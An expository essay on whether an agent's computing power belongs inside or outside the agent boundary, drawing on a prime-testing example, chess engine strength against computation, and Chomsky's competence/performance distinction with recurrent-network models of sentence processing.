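# Whether computing power belongs inside or outside the boundary of a bounded agent

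## The agent boundary and where computing power falls

In artificial intelligence, economics and decision theory, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The usual model divides the world into the agent and its environment. The environment sends the agent a percept, such as a camera image or a price, and the agent sends back an action. The environment then changes and sends the next percept. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from everything it has perceived so far.

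Real agents are bounded agents because they have limited time and memory to compute what to do. The two-part model leaves open whether this computing power belongs to the agent or whether the agent is only an algorithm that runs on outside resources. This choice bears on whether an agent has a definite competence, meaning a single answer to how well it can achieve goals over a stated range of tasks.

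The line between agent and environment is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes' division of mind from matter. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the standard definition in a 2016 wiki entry, *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*: sensory information goes in, motor outputs go out, and nothing else crosses. In his examples, a psychedelic mushroom violates the boundary because it alters the computations with which its eater thinks, as well as causing new sensations. An agent that drops an anvil on its own head also violates it, because the agent stops computing instead of receiving a percept of an anvil. Neither event can happen in a Cartesian universe. A companion entry, Yudkowsky's *Cartesian agent*, describes the common formalisation, in which the agent and the environment are separate Turing machines (idealised computers) that feed their outputs to each other. Each side therefore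 has its own computer, and if the environment's machine waits for its turn, the speed of the agent's machine makes no difference to the exchange.

### Policy, program and machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian distinguish three things that could fall inside the agent boundary. The most abstract is the policy, which they call the agent function, a mapping $f: O^t \to A$ from the percepts up to time $t$ to an action. It does not specify how the action is produced. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) starts from a similar object, a function from histories to probabilities over actions, and explicitly leaves out any mechanism that might produce the behaviour.

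Less abstract is the program $l$, the algorithm together with the data it stores. The remaining candidate is the program together with the machine $M$ that runs it. Russell and Subramanian, who call the machine the architecture, describe it as a fixed interpreter that gets through only a finite number of instructions in each time step. It takes the program, the program's internal state $I$ and the current percept $O$, and returns a new internal state and an action:

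$$\langle I(t+1), A(t)\rangle = M(l, I(t), O(t))$$

A program $l$ running on a machine $M$ produces actions for every possible sequence of percepts, and this mapping from percepts to actions is a policy, $f = \text{Agent}(l, M)$. The policy therefore depends on both the program and the machine. Some policies are computable but cannot be carried out on $M$, because no program on $M$ returns the right action in time, even if one would eventually return it. Russell and Subramanian call a policy feasible for $M$ if some program on $M$ produces it on time, and far fewer policies are feasible than computable.

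### One program on two machines

Take a program that tests whether a whole number is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 4 and so on. It answers "composite" if a division leaves no remainder, and "prime" if it gets past the number's square root without finding a divisor. The environment shows one number at a time and takes an answer after exactly one second. If the program has not finished by then, the default move "pass" is sent instead. The program starts afresh with each number, so the policy depends only on the number shown. A slow machine can do 10 divisions in one second, and a fast one can do 100.

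| Percept | Divisions needed | Policy on the slow machine | Policy on the fast machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 | composite | composite |
| 97 | 8 | prime | prime |
| 221 | 12 | pass | composite |
| 907 | 29 | pass | prime |

Let $d(n)$ be the number of divisions that $n$ requires and $b$ the number the machine can complete before the deadline. Then $f_b(n)$ is the correct answer if $d(n) \le b$, and "pass" otherwise. The slow machine gives $f_{10}$ and the fast machine gives $f_{100}$.

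If the agent is its policy, these are two agents, because $f_{10}(221)$ and $f_{100}(221)$ differ. If the agent is its program, there is one agent in two different circumstances. If the agent is the program with its machine, there are two agents, even where their behaviour matches. The two policies agree on every number below 149, so in an environment that shows only those numbers, there is one agent under the policy reading. The policy reading can also give fewer agents than the program reading, because two programs can have the same policy. For example, a second program that looks up its answers in a stored list of the numbers up to 1,000, and needs one step to do it, has the same policy on the slow machine as the first has on the fast one over that range.

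If a correct answer earns one point and a pass earns none, $f_{10}$ scores two on the four numbers in the table and $f_{100}$ scores four. But the program by itself has no score until someone specifies both a speed and a deadline. The deadline is needed because the slow machine with ten seconds behaves exactly like the fast machine with one. Only the product of the machine's speed and the time allowed by the task matters.

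Recent research on real-time control has the same structure on a larger scale. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) distinguish a synchronous loop, in which the environment waits for the agent's answer, from a real-time loop, in which the environment moves on at fixed intervals and a null action replaces any answer that is not ready. They trained a small language model on waiting versions of two arcade games, Frogger and Snake, and then ran it in the real-time versions. Under high time pressure it lost at least 97% of its reward, although the trained model had not changed. They measure the interval in tokens, the word fragments a language model generates one at a time, so that the result does not depend on the hardware. This amounts to quoting $b$ directly, which merges the machine's speed and the environment's clock into one number, so readers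 can no longer tell which side of the agent boundary it came from.

In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the same kind of loop, that the agent is no longer a function from states to actions but a procedure that runs in time. Their disagreement with Russell and Subramanian is smaller than it sounds. Russell and Subramanian let a policy return a null action while the agent is still thinking, so a procedure on known hardware still has a policy, but one that depends on the hardware. Muppidi and colleagues plot the delay of their game-playing search program separately for three graphics processors, because the same amount of search takes a different time on each. The two groups also differ on what supplies the default move. Russell and Subramanian have the agent's machine issue the null action, whereas Muppidi and colleagues have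 the environment apply its own fallback.

### What else crosses the line

Suppose the agent is the program and the machine is part of the environment. In the equation for $M$, the environment then computes the agent's next internal state, $I(t+1)$, and so writes to the agent's memory at every step. The environment performs each division in the prime test. None of this is a percept, since the program never reads its own speed as data, and none of it is an action. Yet Yudkowsky's definition allows only percepts and actions to cross the boundary, and it counts an outside change to the agent's processing as a violation. With the machine outside, all of the agent's processing comes from across the boundary.

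Supplying computing power seems different from altering how an agent thinks, as long as the machine's speed is constant. The mushroom changes how its eater thinks, while a reliable machine carries out the program exactly as written, so a model can treat the machine's unvarying influence as background, along with the laws of arithmetic. But if another process takes half of the slow machine's time, only 5 divisions fit into the second. The number 97 needs 8, so the output changes from "prime" to "pass" with the same program and the same percept. Moving the machine inside the agent does not help much here, because the competing process then interferes with the agent's internals from outside, as the anvil does.

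So neither placement keeps the boundary clean in general, and each needs some other justification. The main motive for putting the machine outside is that a faster computer does not seem to make an algorithm any cleverer. On the fast machine, the prime test applies the same method and reaches the same verdicts sooner. Computer science has built this intuition into its idea of correctness. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that whether a result meets its specification is by default separate from the resources it takes, with exceptions for real-time systems and for anytime algorithms, which can return their best answer so far whenever something interrupts them. The intuition is least reliable for tasks with deadlines, all of which fall under these exceptions.

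Older work also supports placing computing power outside the agent. The economist Herbert Simon observed in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that if the environment is whatever a chooser must take as given, part of it may lie inside the chooser's own body. An animal's top running speed is such a constraint, and limits on computational capacity may be another. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), Sutton and Barto place the boundary at the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. A program usually cannot set its processor's speed, so by this test the speed falls outside the agent, but the contents of memory, which the program rewrites as it runs, would seem to fall inside.

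The reason to include the machine in the agent is that only a running system does anything. A program on an unplugged disk can't perceive or answer questions. So Russell and Subramanian treat a physical agent as an architecture and a program together. They write the value of program $l$ on machine $M$ in environment $E$ as $V(l, M, E)$, and they call a program bounded optimal if it does as well as any program can on a given machine.

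Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, examines this choice for a simpler computation, a step that shrinks a video game's screen image before a learning algorithm receives it. The algorithm behaves identically whether one counts the step as part of the agent or part of the environment. But the optimal value function, which gives the best reward obtainable from each state and action, differs because the states differ. In Jiang's smallest example, two situations come up equally often, one pays 1 and the other pays 0, only one action is available, and the learner predicts 0.5 for both. The standard theory guarantees the learner an average reward of 0.5 if the two are treated as a single situation that pays at random, but only −0.5 if they are treated as separate. The learner earns 0.5 on average in either case.

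The prime test follows the same pattern. On the slow machine, it scores two points out of four wherever we draw the boundary. The boundary determines whether the two missing points count against the agent or against its circumstances, and we have to settle that to make a claim about competence.

### Embedded agents

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, question whether there is any boundary to draw between an agent and its environment. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, he can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like him dualistic and model him formally as AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs up all computable environments but is itself uncomputable. Emmy is an embedded agent.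 She is part of the world she is trying to change, and its processes run her. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. The formal theory of agents like Emmy is unfinished. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, proposed a measure of intelligence for agents that their environment both computes and can modify, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, were still making precise where AIXI fails as a model of embedded agents.

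Physics does not separate Emmy's computing power from the rest of the world. Yudkowsky makes the same point about human beings, whose atoms are no different in type from the atoms outside them. A modeller may draw the boundary around Emmy's algorithm, her brain or her whole body, depending on the model's purpose. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* formalizes this by treating the split as a frame, one way among others of dividing up the world. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world depending on the activity. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

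Some choices of this kind still fit the facts better than others. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider agents inside environments such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The same rule updates every cell, so the environment does all of the agent's computing. The agent still has an exact boundary if, over some fixed number of steps, the only outside cells that can influence its internal cells are its input cells. It is then equivalent to a policy with memory, acting on an environment that it partly observes. Lewandowski and colleagues treat the states of neighbouring cells as crossing the boundary, but not the update rule, which is the same everywhere. This is an exact version of the earlier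 defence of the constant machine. A process that competed for the agent's computing time would have to appear in the grid as further cells that influence the internal ones, and the condition would fail unless the modeller could count those cells among the agent's inputs.

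## One chess program on slow and fast machines

Since the 1970s, programmers have studied how chess programs improve with computing power. Like the prime test, a chess program, or engine, faces a deadline, because it must move before its clock runs out. But it always has some move ready, and more computation usually finds a better one. Experimenters can vary the program and the machine separately by running one engine at several speeds or several engines at one speed.

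Most chess engines choose a move by searching through their legal moves, the opponent's replies, their own answers to those replies, and so on. At some depth the engine stops, estimates which side stands better, and works back to find the move that leads to the best result against the opponent's best replies. Each position it examines is called a node, and each move by one side is a ply. A faster machine examines more nodes in the time allowed, so it usually searches more plies ahead.

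Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale. If one player's rating is $D$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Only differences matter, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. Most recent measurements use Stockfish, a leading open-source engine. According to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an accurate rating for Stockfish depends on the time limit, the set of openings and the pool of opponents. The rating people quote as the program's therefore describes the program running under those conditions.

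### Strength against computation

Ken Thompson pioneered these experiments in the early 1980s with Belle, then the world champion among chess computers. He varied the depth of search instead of the machine's speed. In 20-game matches between copies of Belle that differed by one ply, at depths from 3 to 8, each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points. A second experiment, with depths up to 9, gave 217. If each extra ply multiplies the number of nodes by about 5.5, searching it in the same time requires about two and a half doublings of speed, so Belle gained roughly 90 to 100 points per doubling.

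*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reviewed these experiments and their successors and concluded that none had enough games to give a reliable figure. By Heinz's formula, a score of 16 out of 20 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true advantage of about 90 to 640 rating points. He then ran 14,650 games between copies of the commercial engine Fritz 6. The deeper-searching copy was 169 points stronger when it searched 7 plies against 6, but only 84 points stronger when it searched 12 against 11. The matches were long enough to show, with 95% confidence, that extra search brought diminishing returns.

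Part of this decline comes from draws, which become more common as both sides improve and pull the score towards one half. A TalkChess forum contributor claimed in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* that the gains stop shrinking if the players replay every drawn game until somebody wins. Heinz's counts only partly support this. Without the draws, the deeper copy of Fritz won 85% of the games at 7 plies against 6 and 75% at 12 against 11, so its advantage still fell from about 301 rating points to 191.

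*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by the LessWrong contributor hippke, covers the widest range of budgets. It estimates how well Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, would have played on older computers. hippke simulated these computers by limiting the number of nodes the engine could search while keeping its memory constant, then matched each node count to a processor of the period. On these estimates, Stockfish 8 would have reached a rating of 2850, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, on a desktop processor from 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat Kasparov in 1997. hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measured node speeds instead of general processor ratings, and the estimated date moved from 1994 to 1997.

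The repeat also gives a rating for each of twelve successive halvings of the budget, from 17.5 million nodes per move down to 4,300. Over that range, Stockfish 8's rating falls from 3302 to 1903. The individual steps are uneven, but averages over four doublings at a time show that the gain shrinks as the budget grows. A doubling adds about 225 points between 4,300 and 68,000 nodes, 101 points between 68,000 and 1.1 million, and 24 points between 1.1 million and 17.5 million.

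The gain from doubling an engine's thinking time also shrinks as that time grows. In *Experiments*, a web page of engine tests, Stockfish 9 gained 109 points from doubling its time when the opposing copy had 15 seconds for 40 moves, but only 45 when the opposing copy had 20 minutes. The second figure comes from only 100 games.

*Useful data*, a collection of results from the Stockfish project, reports more recent matches between Stockfish 14, from 2021, and Stockfish 17, from 2024. The testers held version 17's time fixed and gave version 14 more. In games from ordinary openings, version 14 gained 49 points per doubling when its time rose from 10 to 40 seconds per game, and 26 when it rose from 60 to 240 seconds. In games from lopsided openings, which produce fewer draws, the same increases gained it 62 and 38 points per doubling. The gain from a doubling therefore depends on the openings,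 the engine and its budget.

The gain also depends on how the machine becomes faster. In the same collection, running Stockfish on eight parallel threads improved it by 179 points over a single thread, whereas giving a single thread eight times as long to think improved it by 218. For the prime test, only the product of speed and time mattered. For Stockfish, adding parallel processors is not equivalent to adding time, because the threads duplicate some of each other's work.

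### Trying to take the machine out

Giving every program unlimited computation would be one way to remove the machine from the comparison, but in chess it would also remove the differences between the programs. If the rules force every game to end after a finite number of moves, a program could in principle examine every possible game. It would mark each final position as a win, draw or loss and work backwards, giving each earlier position the value of the best move available to the side whose turn it is. A short program could do this search with no chess knowledge beyond the rules.

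No real machine would finish an exhaustive search for the first move, but with unlimited computation the search plays perfectly and no engine can outscore it. Let $v$ be White's score when both sides play perfectly. Exhaustive search scores at least $v$ as White and at least $1-v$ as Black, so over two games with colours exchanged it scores at least 1 point out of 2, and the best any opponent can do is tie. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* makes the related point that more computing power cannot improve on perfect play. Two perfect players could still score differently against weaker opponents, since one of them might choose drawing moves that are harder to answer. But a rating from such games would measure how well each player exploits mistakes, and would depend on which opponents it faced.

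A fixed work budget distinguishes the programs, but someone has to choose the budget. Computer Chess Index (2026) lists ratings for successive versions of Stockfish on one desktop processor at three time limits. Version 18, released in January 2026, leads version 8 by 521 points when each side has 8 seconds plus a small increment per move. The lead is 348 points with one minute and 356 with 2 minutes 24 seconds. All three are correct measurements of the same two programs, and nothing in the programs makes one time limit the right one. A tournament's time limit may be the natural choice for someone entering that tournament, but the result then describes the program on that machine at that time limit.

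In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested fixing the level of play instead and measuring how much computation an engine needs to reach it. He pointed out that the measured progress then depends on the level chosen. For example, the Stockfish project estimates that Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 to match it in ten-second games, but about 16 times as long in one-minute games. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the tests stopped at a factor of 8.

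The choice of budget can even decide which engine is better. Take two engines, A and B, with invented ratings that depend on the number of seconds per move, $t$:

$$R_A(t) = 2800 + 40\log_2 t, \qquad R_B(t) = 2600 + 80\log_2 t$$

| Seconds per move (invented numbers) | Engine A | Engine B | Expected score of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2800 | 2600 | A: 0.76 |
| 10 | 2933 | 2866 | A: 0.60 |
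| 32 | 3000 | 3000 | equal: 0.50 |
| 100 | 3066 | 3132 | B: 0.59 |

With one second to think, engine A is 200 points ahead of engine B, but B gains 40 points more from each doubling of thinking time, so it catches up after five doublings, at 32 seconds. If the limit stays at one second and both engines move to a machine a hundred times as fast, B pulls ahead, although neither program has changed.

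Something similar happens with real engines. *Experiments* reports matches at equal search depth between Stockfish 8 and ProDeo, an older type of engine. ProDeo scored 92% at 4 plies, but Stockfish took the lead at 10, and ProDeo scored only 30% at 12. These results do not show that ProDeo would win short games, because Stockfish skips many more moves and so does less work than ProDeo at the same shallow depth. The results of hippke's first test come closer to showing that the ranking reverses with the amount of computation. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach 3000 on a processor from the 1990s, although engines of its kind can outperform classical ones on modern hardware.

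Averaging over time budgets would give each engine a single score, but that score depends on how the budgets are weighted. In the invented example, A leads by an average of 67 points if every doubling between 1 and 100 seconds counts equally. If every second counts equally, B leads by 11, because most of the weight falls on the long budgets. The choice of weights can change which engine leads only because each engine is ahead at some budgets.

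### Dividing the credit

Chess has improved through better programs and faster machines together, and people naturally ask how much each contributed. The Stockfish matches contain enough information to try this on a small scale. Six times as much thinking time can stand in for a machine six times as fast. From ordinary openings, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 108 points when both had 10 seconds and by 72 when both had 60. When version 14 had 60 seconds and version 17 had 10, version 14 won by 5. If rating differences add up across matches, these three results place all four combinations on one scale, with the weakest set to zero:

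| | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 0 | 113 |
| Stockfish 17 | 108 | 185 |

The total gain is 185 points. If we change the program first and then the time, the new program earns 108 points and the extra time earns the other 77. If we change the time first, the time earns 113 and the program only 72. The program's share is 58% in one order and 39% in the other, and both calculations are correct. They differ because the two changes interact. If $R(p, t)$ is the rating of program $p$ with $t$ seconds, the size of the interaction is

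$$[R(17, 60) - R(14, 60)] - [R(17, 10) - R(14, 10)] = 72 - 108 = -36$$

These 36 points go to whichever change comes first. Averaging the two orders would give 90 points to the program and 95 to the time, but splitting the 36 points evenly is only a convention. The size of the interaction also depends on the test. With the lopsided openings, the same calculation gives the program 165 points in one order and 164 in the other, out of 322, so the order hardly matters.

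To explain why the program and the machine might interact, Christiano divided progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed two experiments to separate these. The first finds how little computation a new engine needs to beat an old one on the old machine, which measures improvement at the task the old engine was designed for. The second finds how much computation the old engine needs to compete with the new one on the new machine, which also includes the new engine's adaptation to modern hardware.

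In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke tried the second experiment in fast games. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13. An eightfold increase, roughly the growth in the speed of good desktop processors from 2013 to 2021, raised its rating by 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in matches between Stockfish versions, so hippke credited computing power with 30–50% of the progress. But both gaps compare the programs at equal computing power, so they include no gain from hardware. The percentages show how much of the software improvement faster hardware could have replaced, not hardware's share of the total progress.

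*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, studies programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. It compares 20-year-old programs on new hardware with modern programs on 20-year-old hardware, so the changes in software and hardware don't have to be put in order. Progress in algorithms turned out to matter at least as much as progress in hardware. In the Stockfish table, the same comparison is 113 points against 108. It shows which change would have achieved more by itself, but not how to divide the gain when both happen.

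### Chess without search

All of these budgets count computation during the game, but engines also benefit from computation done beforehand. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes an extreme case, a transformer (a type of neural network) that plays strongly by judging moves from the current position, without searching through the possible replies. Its training data came from a conventional engine, which had searched positions and assigned values to moves. Training adjusted the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to predict these values more closely.

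The transformer still has to compute its predictions, but the search behind them was done before the game, and the results are stored as data in the program's parameters. The stored list of answers to the prime test similarly holds the results of divisions done in advance. Unlike the list, which covers only the numbers on it, the transformer can also evaluate positions that did not appear in its training.

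This weakens the main motive for putting the machine outside the agent, which was to credit an algorithm for its cleverness and not for the speed of its computer. If the agent is the program, it includes the transformer's parameters, and with them the results of all the computation used to produce them. The agent then gets full credit for the results of a search that another machine ran the year before, even though it gets none for a search that its own machine runs during the game.

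Conventional engines store earlier computation too. Sunehag lists opening books, endgame tables and trained parameters among the things an engine's ability can depend on. Stockfish has used a trained network to evaluate positions since version 12. In the Computer Chess Index, version 12 leads version 11 by 168 points at the shortest time limit and 90 at the longest. Comparing the two versions counts all of this gain as software, including whatever part came from the computation used in training. The value of stored results also depends on the rest of the program. In the Stockfish project's tests, tables of results for all endgames with up to six pieces added 16 points to Stockfish 11 but only about 3 to Stockfish 15.

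When comparing old and new chess engines, Christiano preferred to exclude stored knowledge that took more computation to produce than the old engine's builders had available. This in effect limits the computation used to make the program as well as the computation used to run it. Sunehag likewise treats building an endgame table and consulting it during play as different tasks, each requiring its own amount of computation. A limit of one second per move covers only consulting the table, so two engines can be equally strong under that limit even if one took a thousand times as much computation to produce.

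## Competence apart from memory limits, in grammar and in agents

In chess, lifting every limit on computation erases the differences between programs, but the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed lifting the limits on speakers to find out what each of them knows. His *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) describes an ideal speaker-listener who knows a language perfectly and never suffers from limited memory, distraction, wandering attention or slips of the tongue. He calls the speaker's knowledge of the language competence, and its use in actual situations performance. Competence in this sense does not measure how well anyone achieves a goal, so it is best called linguistic competence.

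Linguistic competence takes the form of a generative grammar, an explicit system of rules that assigns a structure to every sentence of the language. Chomsky says that such a grammar is not a model of a speaker or a hearer, because it gives no procedure for producing or recognising a sentence. In Russell and Subramanian's terms it is less than a program, since it has the stored knowledge without the algorithm that uses it. Chomsky therefore excludes from competence the speaker's method of applying the rules, as well as memory and attention. A grammar produces no speech by itself, just as software produces no behaviour without hardware, and Chomsky expects any model of real language use to contain a grammar as one component.

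### A sentence that hearers cannot follow

Three rules are enough to separate what a grammar allows from what people can understand:

$$S \to NP\;V_i \qquad NP \to \text{the } N \qquad NP \to \text{the } N \text{ that } NP\;V_t$$

Here $S$ is a sentence, $NP$ a noun phrase and $N$ a noun. $V_i$ is a verb that needs no object, such as "ran away", and $V_t$ is a verb that needs one, such as "chased". The third rule puts a noun phrase inside a noun phrase, so it can apply to its own output. One application gives "The dog that the cat chased ran away", which is easy to follow. A second application, to "the cat", gives "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away", an example from *The language faculty that wasn't* (Christiansen and Chater, 2015). Linguists call this sentence doubly centre-embedded because one clause sits in the middle of a second, which sits in the middle of a third.

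With time and a pencil, a reader can work out that "The dog the cat the mouse bit chased ran away" means that the mouse bit the cat, the cat chased the dog and the dog ran away. The sentence is harder to follow by ear because a listener has to remember each noun until its verb arrives, and the verbs come in the reverse order of their nouns.

| Words heard | Nouns still waiting for a verb |
|---|---|
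| The dog | dog |
| that the cat | dog, cat |
| that the mouse | dog, cat, mouse |
| bit | dog, cat |
| chased | dog |
| ran away | none |

A sentence with $n$ embeddings of this kind makes the hearer hold $n+1$ nouns at once before their verbs arrive. The same story told as "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away" never makes her hold more than one. On the simplest account, a hearer who can hold $m$ such nouns understands up to $m-1$ embeddings, and the grammar describes what she would understand if $m$ were unlimited. Here $m$ plays the same role as the number of divisions $b$ in the prime test.

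People do fail at sentences with two embeddings. In the experiments that Christiansen and Chater review, readers spoke such sentences with the intonation of a list of random words, could not easily memorise or paraphrase them, and judged them ungrammatical. Training and helpful word meanings improved performance only a little. Searches of speech and text in seven European languages found almost no such sentences in speech.

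Chomsky accepts all this but keeps the rules. He calls a sentence acceptable if people find it natural and understand it at once, and grammatical if the rules generate it. A doubly embedded sentence is grammatical but not very acceptable. He argues that a recogniser with bounded memory can handle sentences that branch to the left or right to any length, whereas repeated nesting eventually exceeds any fixed memory. He also thinks the grammar itself could not exclude the unacceptable sentences by limiting how often a rule may apply, since different rules, each applied once, can produce sentences that are just as hard.

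### Whether memory explains the failure or excuses it

Separating competence from memory limits could make the grammar immune to evidence. When hearers accept a sentence that the rules generate, theorists can count it as support, and when hearers reject one, theorists can blame memory. Christiansen and Chater complain that these grammars generate sentences nobody could understand or would ever produce, and that theorists usually accommodate this by positing an infinite linguistic competence behind a finite performance. They write that theorists then added memory limits from outside the grammar solely to reproduce human failures on double embedding.

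Chomsky defends studying competence apart from memory limits by arguing that competence is one of several factors that produce what people say, and that empirical studies of other complex things also separate such factors. Physicists similarly calculate how a body falls in a vacuum and then add air resistance. This is justified because they can measure air resistance by itself, so Chomsky's defence depends largely on whether anyone can test the memory limit separately from the grammar.

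The memory limit passes part of this test. It predicts difficulty where nouns pile up but not where a sentence is merely long, which is roughly what happens. But Chomsky also reports that nesting seems to be harder to understand when a phrase contains another of its own type, such as a relative clause inside a relative clause. A limit on memory size does not explain this, because other nesting may use no less memory. He suggests that hearers have a separate procedure for each type of phrase and struggle to start one again while it is still running. This is plausible, but it is a guess about the hearer's program. The factor that the theory sets aside now includes how the hearer processes language, as well as how much memory the hearer has.

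Comparisons between languages pose a more serious problem for explanations based on a fixed memory limit. English speakers rate "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit ran away", which lacks a verb, as no worse than the complete sentence, and in some experiments as better. French speakers do the same. German and Dutch speakers usually do not in their own languages, but they do when they read English. Their memory capacity presumably stays the same when they switch languages, so a fixed limit that is the same for every language cannot be the whole explanation. Christiansen and Chater attribute the difference to practice, because German and Dutch often place the verb at the end of a clause and their speakers are used to waiting for it.

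Speakers of different languages may still share a memory limit. German speakers sometimes fail to notice a missing verb under heavy load. Christiansen and Chater describe an experiment in which de Vries and colleagues taught German and Dutch speakers sequences of nonsense syllables with three nested pairs. Neither group noticed errors in the second half of the middle pair. Without familiar words to rely on, both groups failed in the same place as English readers do. Practice therefore appears to change how much people can do with a limited memory, so measuring memory alone requires removing the effects of practice.

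### Networks with no separate memory

MacDonald and Christiansen (2002), in *Reassessing working memory*, doubt that readers have a working memory capacity separate from their knowledge of the language. They were answering a theory by the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter, in which each reader has such a capacity and those with more of it cope better with hard sentences. They argue that the capacity to process language arises from a network's architecture and experience together, and cannot vary independently of them.

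Their model is a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and learns to predict the next word. In its standard form,

$$h_t = \sigma(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = g(Vh_t)$$

where $x_t$ encodes the current word, $h_t$ lists the activity of the network's internal units, $y_t$ is its prediction, and $\sigma$ and $g$ are fixed functions. Training adjusts the connection strengths $W$, $U$ and $V$. Whatever the network retains of earlier words is in $h_{t-1}$, and $U$ determines how much of that survives the next step. The same numbers in $U$ also hold part of what the network has learned about grammar. A modeller can choose the number of units before training, but a trained network has no separate store that she could enlarge to make it remember more with the same knowledge.

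The simulations tested two kinds of relative clause. In "the dog that chased the cat", the dog does the chasing, and the words come in the same order as in a simple sentence. In "the dog that the cat chased", an object relative, the words come in an order found only in this construction. MacDonald and Christiansen trained their networks in three rounds of 10,000 sentences each. The networks handled the first kind easily after one round, because they could generalise from simple sentences, and further training improved their performance only on object relatives. Their errors at different stages of training resembled the reading times of people with low and high scores on a test of working memory. A psychologist who tested the networks as if they were people would have concluded that the better-trained ones had larger memories, although the number of units never changed.

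Christiansen and MacDonald later trained such networks on sentences with centre-embedding. The networks predicted that the version with the missing verb would be more acceptable than the complete one. An earlier study had found that people rated the two equally, so Christiansen and MacDonald asked people to judge each sentence word by word as they read, and then to rate it. People rated the incomplete sentences higher, and did so again when the sentences were matched for length and their meanings gave no hint about which noun went with which verb. This counts in the networks' favour because their designers had not built the prediction in.

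Wells, Christiansen and colleagues (2009), in *Experience and sentence processing*, gave adults several weeks of extra practice reading relative clauses. These adults became faster at object relatives in particular, compared with a group given other extra reading. The network account requires this effect of practice, but a theory with a separate memory can also allow for it, because a reader who has learned a construction well may need less memory for it.

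Just and Varma reply to MacDonald and Christiansen in *A hybrid architecture for working memory*. They argue that at some level of description the network is a variant of a small part of their own theory, 3CAPS, in which mental operations share a limited supply of activation. This reply has some force, because the network has a fixed number of units and cannot keep unlimited information about earlier words, so it does have a limit of some sort. But the limit doesn't fix how many nouns the network can keep waiting, which depends on the language it has learned and how often it has met the construction. Keenan, Hyönä and Kaakinen (2003), in *Incorporating semantics and individual differences in models of working memory*, similarly ask whether it makes sense to call a person's working memory small if its capacity depends on the knowledge that a particular task draws on.

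An account based on experience explains the difficulty of double embeddings partly by their rarity, but they may be rare because speakers avoid difficult constructions. Christiansen and Chater partly resolve this circularity. Their networks favour links between neighbouring words even before training, so some of the difficulty comes from the architecture and would remain in a language that used embedding freely. A theorist can therefore distinguish architecture from experience as sources of the difficulty, even though no test of the trained network measures either alone.

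### Dividing up an agent's competence

The LessWrong post *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* proposes a similar separation for agents in general. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but the post argues that this describes general competence. An agent that loses its legs can achieve fewer goals, but it would be odd to call it less intelligent. A company can do more than any individual, but part of its advantage is that it acts on the world through many more channels.

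Competence in the post's sense depends on perception, actuation (the means of acting on the world), cognitive hardware, cognitive software and how they connect. Processing speed and data storage thus contribute to competence but are distinct from intelligence. The post suggests that studying these factors one by one could answer questions such as what happens if an agent's processing speed doubles and nothing else changes.

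Cognition, the translation of observations into actions, can take place at three levels:

- **Level 1** is a lookup table, in which each observation leads directly to an action.
- **Level 2** is an algorithm or model that works out an action from observations and perhaps from memories or current preferences. The post calls this "Understanding". Storing its results produces a level 1 table, as with the list of answers for the prime test.
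- **Level 3** is any algorithm that changes level 2, or level 3 itself, according to some measure of improvement. The post reserves the word "Intelligence" for this.

With a given body, level 2 largely determines how competent an agent is. Intelligence contributes indirectly, by producing understanding that the agent lacks, and may make no difference in a familiar environment. It matters when another factor changes, such as when the hardware suddenly doubles and the agent needs intelligence to make use of it. The effect of doubling processing speed therefore depends on the agent. An agent with only the first two levels gains only what the speed adds to its existing algorithm, while an agent with level 3 may rewrite the algorithm to suit the new hardware. Christiano found the same problem in chess, where some of the progress came from software adapted to bigger computers.

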